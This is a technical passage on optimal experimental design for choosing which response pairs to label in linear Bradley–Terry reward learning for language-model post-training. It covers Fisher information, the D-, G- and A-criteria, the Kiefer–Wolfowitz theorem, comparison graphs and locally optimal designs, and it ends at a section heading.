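# Optimal Experimental Design for Choosing Preference Comparisons in Linear Reward Learning

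## The linear reward model and what makes a comparison informative

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to make when each one takes time or money. The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith published optimal designs for fitting polynomial curves in 1918. The same reasoning now applies to people's judgements of which of two texts from a language model is better. Developers buy these judgements in bulk and fit a numerical score, the reward, to them. They can generate many more pairs of texts than they can pay people to judge, so they have to choose which pairs to send out. The simplest way is to choose at random, while an optimal design chooses the pairs that should give the most precise estimate of the reward for the same money.

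### From judgements to a reward

A program that learns to play Go gets its reward from the rules of the game, which determine whether it wins or loses. Most writing tasks offer no such signal, so developers have to build the reward from human data (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*). They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the procedure for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The developers draw prompts from an existing dataset and sample several responses to each. A human labeller ranks the responses, and a reward model learns to reproduce the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses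 score higher. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the same labels without a separate reward model.

People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which is a large part of why comparisons became the standard form of data. Comparisons are still expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with data typically delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. Generating extra responses costs little relative to labeling them, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating more responses than will be labeled and spending the labeling budget on the most informative pairs.

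A *pair* is one prompt with two candidate responses. An annotator labels a pair by picking the better response. The *candidate pool* holds N unlabelled pairs, and the *label budget* n is the number of labels the developers can buy. The baseline, *uniform sampling*, draws pairs from the pool with equal probability.

### The linear Bradley–Terry model

The linear reward model describes each response to a prompt with d numbers, called features, which in practice usually come from inside a neural network. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with an unknown weight vector θ. Zhu and colleagues treat the features as known and fixed. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since InstructGPT's developers continued to train the features along with the weights.

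The link from rewards to choices goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 modelled paired comparisons by giving each item a positive strength. Item i beats item j with a probability equal to i's strength divided by the sum of the two. Taking logarithms of the strengths turns this into a logistic model, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) sets out. With the linear reward in place of the log-strength, it becomes

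P(first response wins) = σ(z·θ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The vector z is the *feature difference*, the features of the first response minus those of the second. The number z·θ is the pair's *logit*, the difference between the two rewards. The first response wins 50% of the time when the logit is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 98% when it is 4.

Only differences enter this formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every response changes no probability, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effect, not by its raw scores. Anything that depends on the prompt alone, such as its topic, has the same value for both responses and cancels, so its weight cannot be estimated from any number of labels. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*,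 conclude that fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression with z as the input and no intercept. An intercept would represent a preference for whichever response appears first on the screen.

Maximum likelihood chooses the θ under which the observed labels are most probable. Write y = 1 if the first response won and y = 0 if it lost, and p for the model's win probability. One label then adds

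y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood, and the gradient of this term with respect to θ is (y − p) z. So each label pulls θ along its own feature difference, by an amount equal to the surprise. If the model gave the first response a 95% chance, a win pulls with strength 0.05 and a loss with strength 0.95. The fit is the point where all the pulls cancel. The log-likelihood is concave, so a standard optimiser will not get stuck at a false peak. With very few labels, though, some θ may predict every one of them correctly, and the likelihood then keeps rising as θ grows without limit. A penalty on the size of θ prevents this. It amounts to a Gaussian prior, as Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, explains.

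### The information in one label

How sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak determines how precisely the data fix θ. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so differentiating the gradient (y − p) z once more gives −p(1 − p) zzᵀ. The outcome y has dropped out. A label's contribution to the curvature is the same whichever response wins, and its expected value, the *Fisher information* of the label, is

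p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

This is a d-by-d matrix, and the contributions of independent labels add up.

The matrix zzᵀ depends on the direction and length of the feature difference z. A label gives information about θ only along z, and doubling the length of z quadruples zzᵀ. The scalar p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome. It peaks at 0.25, when the two responses are equally likely to win, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Shen and colleagues compare the last case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which is of little use for rating either player.

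The two factors, feature difference and outcome variance, work against each other. Responses with very different features tend to have very different rewards, which makes the winner nearly certain. A near-tie has the largest outcome variance, but if the two responses are near-copies, z is almost zero and the label gives almost no information. A good pair has a large feature difference and an uncertain winner.

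### The confidence ellipsoid

A *design* π assigns each pair in the pool a weight, the share of the labels it receives, and the weights sum to one. Two matrices summarise a design:

V(π) = Σ πᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ  and  H(π, θ) = Σ πᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The first is the *design matrix*, which anyone can compute before buying a single label. The second is the *Fisher information matrix* per label, and it depends on the unknown θ through the win probabilities. For a large budget the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately Gaussian with covariance matrix H⁻¹/n. The plausible values of θ then fill an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂, namely all θ for which

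n (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ c.

The constant c sets the confidence level; with two features and 95% confidence, it is 5.99. The ellipsoid's axes lie along the eigenvectors of H, and each axis's length is proportional to one over the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

Suppose one eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller than another. The ellipsoid is then ten times longer in the direction of the smaller eigenvalue, and estimating that direction as precisely as the other would take a hundred times as many labels. Such a gap arises easily when the responses in a pool differ mostly in length and seldom in accuracy. The labels then determine the weight on length precisely but leave the weight on accuracy almost unknown. The fitted model may still do well on held-out pairs from the same pool, since those also differ mostly in length. It fails when reinforcement learning moves the language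 model towards responses that differ in accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error of θ̂ shrinks like √(d/n) whichever pairs make up the data, but it measures the error in a norm defined by the data's own design matrix, so it hardly limits the error in directions the data barely cover. They also construct a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many labels the developers collect. In the same case, a cautious variant that marks down responses the data cover poorly has a loss that shrinks like 1/√n. Experimental design tries to prevent the poor coverage that this variant has to work around.

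### Measures of a good design

A larger information matrix is better, but two matrices can't always be ranked by size, because one design may be more precise in one direction and less precise in another. Choosing between such designs requires a criterion. Three are relevant here, and each can be applied to either V or H.

- The **D-criterion** maximises the determinant, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid.
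- The **G-criterion** minimises the largest *prediction variance* over the pool. The prediction variance of a pair is zᵀH⁻¹z, and dividing it by n gives the approximate error variance of the pair's estimated logit. The version with V in place of H leaves out the outcome variances.
- The **A-criterion** minimises the trace of the inverse matrix, which is the sum of the error variances of the d coordinates of θ.

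With V, the D-criterion and the G-criterion turn out to have the same optimal designs, a classical theorem.

A small example shows what the criteria favor. The pool has three pairs with two features each: z₁ = (2, 0), z₂ = (1, 0) and z₃ = (0, 1). Pairs 1 and 2 point in the same direction, but the responses in pair 1 are twice as far apart. One allocation splits the labels equally among the three pairs, as uniform sampling does on average. The other gives half to pair 1, half to pair 3 and none to pair 2.

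| | Equal thirds | Half to pair 1, half to pair 3 |
|---|---|---|
| V (diagonal entries; the others are zero) | 5/3, 1/3 | 2, 1/2 |
| Determinant of V | 0.56 | 1 |
| Prediction variance, pair 1 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Prediction variance, pair 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prediction variance, pair 3 | 3 | 2 |

The second allocation is better for every pair, including pair 2, which it never labels, because a label on pair 1 provides four times as much of the same information as a label on pair 2. This allocation is both D-optimal and G-optimal, since no other has a larger determinant or a smaller worst-case variance. With 90 labels, it matches the ellipsoid volume that equal thirds would give with 121 labels, and the largest prediction variance that equal thirds would give with 135. The A-optimal allocation instead gives a third of the labels to pair 1 and two thirds to pair 3. That lowers the trace of V⁻¹ from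 2.5 to 2.25 but raises the largest prediction variance back to 3. Unlike the other two criteria, the A-criterion depends on the units of each feature, which is one reason to be wary of it when the features come from a neural network and have no natural scale.

The calculations so far used V, which treats every outcome as equally uncertain. Let θ be (2, 0) instead. Pair 1 now has a logit of 4 and an outcome variance of about 0.018, and pair 2 has a logit of 2 and an outcome variance of about 0.105. Multiplying the variances by the squared lengths, 4 and 1, gives 0.07 for pair 1 and 0.105 for pair 2, so pair 2, which looked redundant before, is now the better one to label.

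Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to the D- and G-criteria because both depend on the width of each pair's confidence interval but not on where it lies. If the interval for a logit runs from 1 to 5, the first response is almost certainly better, and more labels on that pair will not change that conclusion. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is far narrower but does not settle which response is better. The objection is sound if the aim is to identify the better response in every pair, as it is for Zhao and Jun. It is weaker when the reward is then used to train a language model, because the size of the reward also matters there. Under the standard training objective, which Han and colleagues write out, the ideal model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times an exponential of its reward.

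### From weights to a list of pairs

Each pair must receive a whole number of labels, and the counts must sum to n. Finding the best counts can be a hard combinatorial problem, as Bhatia and Coey note in a programming tutorial on experiment design. Statisticians therefore let each pair's share of the budget be continuous, which makes the problem convex and solvable with standard software. This approximation is accurate when the budget is much larger than the number of distinct pairs. The developers then round the shares to whole-number counts or, as Han and colleagues do, draw n pairs at random with the shares as probabilities. The approximation is less well suited to preference data, because the pool often holds more pairs than the budget can cover and each chosen pair gets one label. Shen and colleagues therefore look for a subset of pairs instead of continuous shares.

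A *non-adaptive* design fixes all the pairs before any labels arrive. For example, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) compute a distribution over the possible questions and elicit answers in proportion to it. Vendors find it easier to organise annotators around a finished list. An *adaptive* method fits a reward to the labels so far, scores the remaining pairs, collects labels for another batch and fits again. Its advantage is that the fitted reward provides estimates of the win probabilities, and hence of H. The original version of RLHF was already adaptive. It kept several reward predictors and asked people about the comparisons on which the predictors disagreed most, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025).

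For a developer who adds one pair at a time, the D-criterion reduces to a short formula. If Λ is the information matrix of the labels already in hand, one more label on a pair multiplies its determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) zᵀΛ⁻¹z.

The best next pair is thus the one with the most uncertain logit, after weighting by the outcome variance p(1 − p). A second label on the same pair adds less information than the first, which has already reduced the uncertainty in that direction, so the rule automatically spreads the labels out. Zhu and colleagues suggest nearly the same rule, but without the p(1 − p) weighting. It selects the responses whose feature difference is least covered by past data.

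The Stanford textbook's slides on elicitation state, without citing a source, that well-chosen comparisons can save up to 80% of the annotation cost. In the three-pair pool, the saving was between a quarter and a third. A real pool may hold a hundred thousand pairs with hundreds of features. At that scale, even the theoretical advantage over uniform sampling is far from obvious, because a large random sample may already cover most directions well. We therefore need to establish how much a design can gain in theory, when the linear model is exactly true, and how much of that gain remains in practice, when the features come from a neural network, the annotators are tired or disagree, and the developers want a better language model more than a precise θ.

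## Exact results on paired comparisons from statistics and psychometrics

Statisticians worked out many optimal designs by hand. Kirstine Smith's 1918 designs for polynomials up to the sixth degree minimised the largest variance of the fitted curve, which is the G-criterion. Other statisticians maximised the determinant of the information matrix. For decades nobody knew that the two criteria give the same optimal designs, until *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960) proved it.

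### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

Take a pool whose feature differences span all d dimensions. The following three conditions on a design π are equivalent:

1. π maximises the determinant of V(π).
2. π minimises the largest prediction variance zᵢᵀV(π)⁻¹zᵢ over the pool.
3. The largest prediction variance over the pool equals d.

The core of the proof is one identity. Average the prediction variances, giving each pair its weight in the design:

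Σ πᵢ zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ = trace(V⁻¹ Σ πᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ) = trace(V⁻¹V) = d.

The average variance is d for every design with an invertible V, so the largest variance is at least d. In the earlier pool of three pairs with two features, giving each pair a weight of one third produced variances of 2.4, 0.6 and 3, which average to d = 2.

If we move a small share of the labels to pair i and scale the other weights down to match, the log-determinant changes at the rate zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ − d. If some pair has a variance above d, moving labels to it raises the determinant, so the design is not D-optimal. If no pair has a variance above d, no small shift raises the determinant, and because the log-determinant is concave, no large shift does either. Conditions 1 and 3 are therefore equivalent. A design that meets condition 3 has a largest variance of d, the lowest possible value, so it also meets condition 2. Conversely, a D-optimal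 design always exists and attains this value, so any design that minimises the largest variance must attain it too.

Every pair with a positive weight in an optimal design therefore has a variance of exactly d, because the weighted average of the variances is d and none exceeds it. In the three-pair pool, the two pairs that received labels both had a variance of 2.

The theorem is useful for checking whether a design is optimal. Showing directly that no other design has a larger determinant may be difficult, but checking condition 3 takes one pass over the pool. Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommend guessing a family of designs, maximising the determinant within it, and then checking the resulting design against condition 3.

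They assumed that all measurements have the same variance, but labels in the Bradley–Terry model have different variances. The theorem still holds for any fixed θ if each z is multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), which turns V into H. Mukherjee and colleagues extended the theorem to matrices, for questions in which a person ranks several responses.

### How many pairs a design needs

A design must include at least d pairs, or V has no inverse. The V of any design can be reproduced with at most d(d + 1)/2 + 1 pairs, which is the bound that Kiefer and Wolfowitz give. It follows from a theorem of Carathéodory, which states that a weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points. Here V is a weighted average of the matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ, and k is d(d + 1)/2, the number of free entries in a symmetric d-by-d matrix. For an optimal design, d(d + 1)/2 pairs are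 enough, because all its pairs satisfy zᵀV⁻¹z = d, which is a linear equation in the entries of zzᵀ and removes one dimension.

With 10 features, the bound is 55 pairs, which is enough for a pool of any size. With 1,000 features, it is 500,500 pairs, more than most developers can afford to label, so the bound is little help. An optimal design with exactly d pairs gives them all the same weight, because the determinant is then a constant times the product of the weights, and weights with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

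### Items without features

The oldest applications did not describe items by features. In 1929, Ernst Zermelo used what we now call the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the strength of chess players in tournaments. In this setting, each of m items has its own unknown reward, and the feature difference of a pair is a vector with a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. Only differences in reward matter, so one item's reward can be set to zero, leaving d = m − 1 unknowns.

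A design is then a graph, with items as points and compared pairs as edges. Give each edge the weight πᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), the pair's share of the labels times its outcome variance. The information matrix H is the *Laplacian* of this graph. Its diagonal entries are the total edge weights at each item, and its off-diagonal entries are minus the weights of the single edges. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians*, combine this with Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem. Delete the row and column of one item, and the determinant of what remains is

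Σ over spanning trees T of Π over edges in T of (edge weight).

A *spanning tree* is a set of m − 1 edges that connects all the items without forming a loop. A D-optimal design therefore maximises the weighted number of spanning trees. If the graph has two separate parts, it has no spanning tree and the determinant is zero, because no label gives information about the difference in reward between the parts.

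With three items of equal merit, every outcome variance is 1/4, a constant we can omit. The determinant is then π₁₂π₁₃ + π₁₂π₂₃ + π₁₃π₂₃. Dividing the labels equally among all three pairs gives 1/3, while dividing them equally between only two pairs gives 1/4.

For any number of items of equal merit, the optimal design is the balanced *round robin*, in which every pair receives the same share of comparisons. By symmetry, all pairs then have the same prediction variance. The weighted average of these variances is d, so each one equals d and condition 3 holds. Uniform sampling from all possible pairs gives a round robin on average, so the optimal design's only advantage over it here is a more even spread of labels. With unequal merits, the optimal design may drop many pairs. Even so, Röttger and colleagues found that the comparisons made in two real data sets were less efficient than an equal-weight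 round robin would have been.

### How the error depends on the comparison graph

A round robin compares every pair, so 100 items require at least 4,950 labels. Graphs with fewer comparisons differ greatly in quality, and the determinant alone may not distinguish them. For ten items of equal merit, a star compares one central item with each of the other nine, while a chain compares item 1 with item 2, item 2 with item 3, and so on. Each graph has nine edges and a single spanning tree, so with equal weights the determinants are identical.

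| Ten items, equal merits, computed with V | Round robin | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed for the same ellipsoid volume | 1 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Largest prediction variance over all pairs | 9 | 18 | 81 |
| Sum of the error variances (rewards centred at zero) | 40.5 | 72.9 | 148.5 |

In the chain, the estimated difference between the first and last items accumulates the errors of nine comparisons, whereas in the star any two items are at most two comparisons apart. The D- and G-criteria have the same optimum, but they can rank suboptimal designs quite differently.

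*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) bounds the worst-case total squared error of the estimated rewards for m items and n comparisons. The bounds require only that the rewards lie within a fixed range, not that the items have equal merit. The error is of order m²/n for the best graphs, which include the complete graph, the star and *expanders* (graphs with few edges per item but no bottleneck). For the chain, the ring and the barbell (two fully connected groups joined by a single edge), the error is at least of order m³/n, and the proven upper bound is of order m⁴/n.

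Their upper bound is proportional to m/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian built from the comparison shares. A bottleneck in the graph makes λ₂ small, which increases the bound. For small budgets they recommend a low-degree expander, because covering every pair in the complete graph once takes at least m(m − 1)/2 labels. For a square grid, their upper and lower bounds are too far apart to show whether the grid is among the best graphs.

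They also tested five graphs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of three experiments, they randomly assigned 140 workers to the graphs and had them compare the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. Each estimate used five workers' answers. The complete graph generally did best and the chain worst, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for avoiding bottlenecks, though these tasks have correct answers, unlike most judgments about which of two essays is better.

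Whether the star is a good design depends on the model. Under Bradley–Terry, reward differences add up along a path, so comparing two items with the centre also gives a comparison between them. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) drops that assumption and finds that a connected graph is then not enough for accurate estimation. If a large group of items are never compared directly with each other, as with the outer items of a star, the error may stay large however many labels are collected.

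In preference data for language models, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph has a separate part for each prompt and the labels don't connect rewards across prompts. Fitting a separate reward to each response also gives no estimate for responses that nobody has compared. Computing rewards from features solves both problems, because a label on one pair then gives information about every pair with a similar feature difference.

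### Items built from attributes

Psychologists and market researchers adopted such a model decades ago. They describe an item, say a laptop bag, by attributes such as size, colour and whether it has a handle. Abdalla El-Helbawy and Ralph Bradley derived optimal designs for Bradley–Terry experiments with such items in 1978. The aim is to estimate the *main effects*, the amount each attribute adds to the reward on its own. Sometimes the model also includes *interactions*, such as a handle being worth more on a large bag.

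Suppose each item has k attributes with two levels each, coded −1 and +1. In a model with only main effects, the feature difference is 0 for each attribute on which the two items agree and 2 or −2 for each on which they differ. The label gives no information about the effect of an attribute whose difference is 0, so it makes sense to choose pairs that differ on every attribute. Street and Burgess call these *foldover* pairs in *Optimal and Near-Optimal Pairs for the Estimation of Effects*.

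The theorem confirms that foldover pairs are optimal. If the design uses all of them equally, the off-diagonal entries of V cancel and V is 4 times the identity matrix. A pair that differs in s attributes has a squared length of 4s, so its prediction variance is s. Since s cannot exceed k, the number of unknowns, condition 3 holds.

Interactions change the answer. The feature for the interaction of two attributes is the product of their levels. Reversing both levels leaves the product unchanged, so a foldover pair has a 0 for every two-way interaction and provides no information about any of them. To learn about an interaction, exactly one of its two attributes has to differ. A pair that differs in s attributes does this for s(k − s) interactions. Add the s main effects, and the number of nonzero coordinates is

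s + s(k − s) = s(k + 1 − s),

which is largest at s = (k + 1)/2. With an odd number of attributes, the optimal design consists of all pairs that differ in just over half of them. With an even number, it combines the pairs that differ in k/2 and in k/2 + 1. Street and Burgess credit the result to two independent proofs, one by van Berkum, in *Optimal paired comparison designs for factorial experiments*, and a later one by Street, Bunch and Moore.

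*Optimal paired comparison designs for first-order interactions* (Grasshoff, Grossmann and colleagues, 2003) shows the same pattern for attributes with more levels. The items in a pair should differ in every attribute if there are no interactions, but in only about (I − 1)/I of the attributes if there are two-way interactions and each attribute has I levels. With four levels, that is about three quarters. *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (2018) derives designs for interactions among three attributes, and other work since 2003 covers third-order interactions, which involve four.

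### A case with three binary attributes

Three binary attributes give 8 possible items and 28 pairs. Of these, 12 differ in one attribute, 12 differ in two, and 4 differ in all three, such as (0, 0, 0) against (1, 1, 1). The last kind are called foldover pairs. The table lists the number of labels each design needs to match the optimal ellipsoid volume, assuming equal merits. The model has three unknowns with main effects alone and six with two-way interactions included.

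| Pairs used, with equal weights | Main effects only | With two-way interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pairs that differ in one attribute | 3 times the optimum | 1.41 times |
| 12 pairs that differ in two attributes | 1.5 times | optimal |
| 4 foldover pairs | optimal | cannot estimate them |
| All 28 pairs (uniform sampling) | 1.75 times | 1.17 times |

Uniform sampling needs 75% more labels than the optimal design to estimate main effects, but only 17% more when the model includes interactions. This difference grows with the number of attributes. With nine attributes, uniform sampling needs almost twice the optimal number of labels for the main effects alone, but only about 11% more for all 45 main effects and interactions. Random pairs differ in about half of the attributes, which is close to the best number when interactions matter.

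The table also shows the danger of fitting a design too closely to its model. A researcher who wrongly assumes there are no interactions will choose the four foldover pairs, and the resulting data cannot reveal the mistake. Uniform sampling would have revealed it, with a moderate loss of efficiency.

Designs that practitioners construct themselves can do worse than uniform sampling. Street and Burgess examined a common method that uses the first k columns of a 2k-column table of balanced combinations for one item and the remaining columns for the other. With four attributes, one such table yields 16 pairs, 4 of which compare an item with itself. This design has a D-efficiency of about 60%, so it needs about 1.7 times as many labels as an optimal design. Another table of the same size gives a design with an efficiency of about 50%. A design of four well-chosen foldover pairs has an efficiency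 of 100%.

A market researcher can put any combination of attributes on a card, whereas developers can sample many responses and compute their features but cannot request a response that reverses every feature of another, so the attribute designs are mainly a reference point. Even in the field that developed them, *Optimal designs for third-order interactions in paired comparison experiments* (2019) recommends designs with very many pairs chiefly as a benchmark for smaller ones.

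### A cap on how many attributes may differ

People struggle to weigh ten differences at once. A common way to avoid overloading them is to let the two items differ in only some attributes, as Großmann, Graßhoff and Schwabe describe. In *Optimal 2^K Paired comparison Designs for Partial Profiles*, Schwabe, Grasshoff and colleagues derive the best designs for binary attributes when each question presents only some of the attributes.

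For main effects, if at most S of the k attributes may differ, the best pairs differ in exactly S, and each label contains S/k as much information as it would without this limit. With ten attributes and a limit of four, the design needs 2.5 times as many labels to get the same information. The limit is worthwhile only if people answer the simpler questions much more reliably. With interactions in the model, a moderate limit may lose no information. For nine attributes, the optimal pairs differ in only five, so a limit of five loses nothing as long as people still see the full description of both items.

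### Equal merits and the debate over utility balance

The round robin and all of these attribute designs are optimal under the assumption that the items are equally good, so that every win probability is 1/2. H is then V/4 for every design, so the best design does not depend on the unknown θ. Großmann, Holling and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of Efficient Designs for Choices Between Two Options* that, under this assumption, a design that is optimal for ordinary linear measurements is also optimal for choices. Van Berkum makes the assumption in *Exact paired comparison designs for quadratic models* because the covariance matrix depends on the unknown parameters, and a designer has to assume something about them. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem and the spanning-tree formula do not need equal merits, but applying them to H requires a value of θ. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired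 Comparison Model* shows that the best design changes substantially with that value.

Foldover pairs perform poorly when the assumption fails. Suppose the three binary attributes each have a weight of 1. The pair (0, 0, 0) against (1, 1, 1) then has a logit of magnitude 6, and the better item wins 99.8% of the time. The pair (0, 0, 1) against (1, 1, 0) has a logit of magnitude 2 and an outcome variance about forty times as large, but the design gives both pairs the same number of labels.

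Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, argued against the standard practice in marketing on the grounds that researchers usually have a rough idea of the weights and should use it to choose options with similar total value, which they called *utility balance*. Starting from a standard design, they swapped and relabelled attribute levels to bring the options in each question closer in value. Across five designs, this cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%. The savings shrank but remained substantial when the assumed weights were badly wrong. They treated balance as one goal to trade off against others, including how much the options differ.

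The best-known criticism concerns a different type of question. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied a popular commercial program that asks each respondent *how much* they prefer one option to another. After every answer, the program updates its estimates and selects a pair that looks nearly balanced. Hauser and Toubia identified two faults:

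- **Bias.** A pair may look balanced partly because of errors in earlier answers, so its true difference tends to be larger than the estimate. In their simulation, the program overestimated a true weight of 10 by 18% and a true weight of 100 by 12%. When they removed the balance rule, the bias disappeared. A related selection effect has worried researchers who use adaptive comparisons to grade schoolwork.
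- **Lost information.** An answer on a numerical scale has the same error variance whether or not the options are balanced, so balance gains nothing and only restricts the choice of pairs. The simulated loss of efficiency was 26.5%.

Neither fault is a strong objection to Huber and Zwerina's work, because they asked for choices and fixed their questions in advance. Hauser and Toubia accept that balance helps with choices, since the variance of a choice's outcome does depend on how close the options are. They also tested one adaptive method for choice questions, which showed no such bias and was 3% more efficient than fixed questions.

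But even with choices, pairs can be too balanced. If every labelled pair is an exact tie, then z·θ = 0 for all of them, so Hθ = 0 and H has no inverse. The labels may determine the direction of θ very precisely, but they contain no local information about its length. Doubling θ would leave all these win probabilities at 50% but double the reward differences that the developers then use to train the language model.

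## Designs that depend on the unknown reward

The best design generally depends on the outcome variances p(1 − p). These variances depend on θ, which the labels are meant to estimate. Statisticians call a design *locally optimal* if it is optimal for one assumed value of θ.

### The best pair with one feature

With a single feature, z and θ are numbers, and one label has information p(1 − p)z². Writing u = zθ for the logit turns this into

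u² σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) / θ².

Suppose first that developers can make z as large as they like. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives 2/u − tanh(u/2) = 0, or

u tanh(u/2) = 2.

The positive solution is u ≈ 2.4, a win probability of about 0.92, so the best pair has a clear favorite. A pair with a logit of 0.5 gives 13% as much information as the best pair, because its two responses hardly differ in the feature. A logit of 4 gives 64% as much, and a logit of 6 gives 20%.

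But the developers need to know θ to find a pair with a logit of 2.4. If their guess is twice the true value, they choose pairs with a true logit of 1.2 and need 1.7 times as many labels as they would with the right guess. If their guess is half the true value, the true logit is 4.8 and they need even more labels, 2.4 times as many as with the right guess.

Real feature differences have a limited length. If the longest z in the pool has a logit below 2.4, it is the best choice, and the developers can find it without knowing θ. A shorter difference is better only when some logits exceed 2.4.

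With several features, near-ties become more useful. A pair whose feature difference z is at right angles to θ is an exact tie, and it gives the most information possible for the length of z, but none about the length of θ. The D-optimal design must provide information about both the direction and the length of θ. With two features and a limit on the length of z that allows very large logits, the design uses two kinds of pair, both with a logit of about 1.5 and a win probability of about 0.82.

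### Three items with unequal rewards

Elementary examples in *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* illustrate how the best design depends on the rewards. Take three items without features, whose rewards are 0, g and 2g. When g is 0, the round robin is optimal. As g grows, the comparison of the best item with the worst becomes more predictable and its share of the labels falls. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz condition shows when the share reaches zero. This happens once

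1/w₁₂ + 1/w₂₃ ≤ 1/w₁₃,

where w is the outcome variance of each pair. For equally spaced rewards the threshold is g ≈ 1.06, at which each item beats the next one down 74% of the time. Beyond that point, the best design compares only neighbours and splits the labels equally between the two pairs.

The remaining design is a path through the three items. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* proves the general result that whenever a D-optimal design uses only as many pairs as there are unknowns, its pairs form a path. The chain can therefore be the best design for items of very unequal merit, even though it did badly for ten items of equal merit.

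However, the developer has to choose the right path. With g = 2, the round robin needs 30% more labels than the optimal path to reach the same ellipsoid volume, but a developer who wrongly believes that the middle item is best would choose a path that needs 2.4 times as many.

### Ways round the circularity

The simplest approach is to assume θ = 0, as the classical attribute designs do, and compute the design from V alone. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that designs of this kind, including the one by Mukherjee and colleagues, leave out the outcome variances and so need not be optimal. That is correct, but the possible loss is limited. If no logit in the pool exceeds B in size, every outcome variance lies between σ(B)(1 − σ(B)) and 1/4, and the design for θ = 0 needs at most

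1 / [4σ(B)(1 − σ(B))]

times as many labels as the best one. The factor is 1.3 for B = 1 and 2.4 for B = 2, but 14 for B = 4. Assuming θ = 0 is therefore reasonable when annotators often disagree about which response is better, and risky when the pool contains many pairs with an obvious winner.

A Bayesian design replaces the single guess with a prior distribution over θ and maximises the average of log det H(π, θ) over that prior. This helps only if the prior contains some information about which items are better. If the prior treats the three items alike, relabelling them leaves the average unchanged. Because the criterion is also concave, comparing each pair equally often is optimal, which is the round robin again. In sport, players' past results often provide prior knowledge. Glickman and Jensen, in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, note that typical paired-comparison designs have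 difficulty using such knowledge, which matters for tournament schedules.

Shen and colleagues also use the name "Bayesian D-optimality" for a simpler rule, which maximises the determinant of H plus a multiple of the identity matrix, using a single current estimate of each win probability. The extra term comes from a normal prior on θ and keeps the determinant above zero when there are few labels.

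This rule is closely related to *Bayesian active learning by disagreement* (BALD), a method from machine learning. BALD selects the pair whose label has the highest mutual information with θ, that is, the pair for which the outcome is uncertain overall although individual plausible values of θ predict it confidently. The entropy of a Gaussian distribution is a constant plus half the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. When the posterior distribution of θ is Gaussian, reducing its entropy therefore means increasing the determinant of the information matrix, as Shen and colleagues point out. If s² is the posterior variance of a pair's logit, the expected reduction is approximately

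½ log(1 + p(1 − p)s²),

and for small s² both this and the mutual information are close to ½p(1 − p)s². The two rules then choose the same pairs. They differ when there are few labels and s² is large. A label with two possible outcomes can supply at most one bit, but for an evenly matched pair the determinant formula exceeds one bit once s² is above 12. BALD does not have this fault, though it requires a posterior distribution and not just an estimate.

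A third approach is to prepare for the worst θ. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* proposes *maximin efficient* designs. A design's efficiency at a given θ measures how well it performs relative to the best design for that θ, and a maximin efficient design maximises the lowest efficiency over all θ. Minimising the worst-case error directly does not help choose a design, because a large enough θ makes almost every outcome certain, so any design gives almost no information. For three items, the round robin is maximin efficient and never needs more than 1.5 times as many labels as the best design, whatever the rewards are.

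The fourth option is an adaptive design, which re-estimates θ after each batch.

### The sequential algorithm

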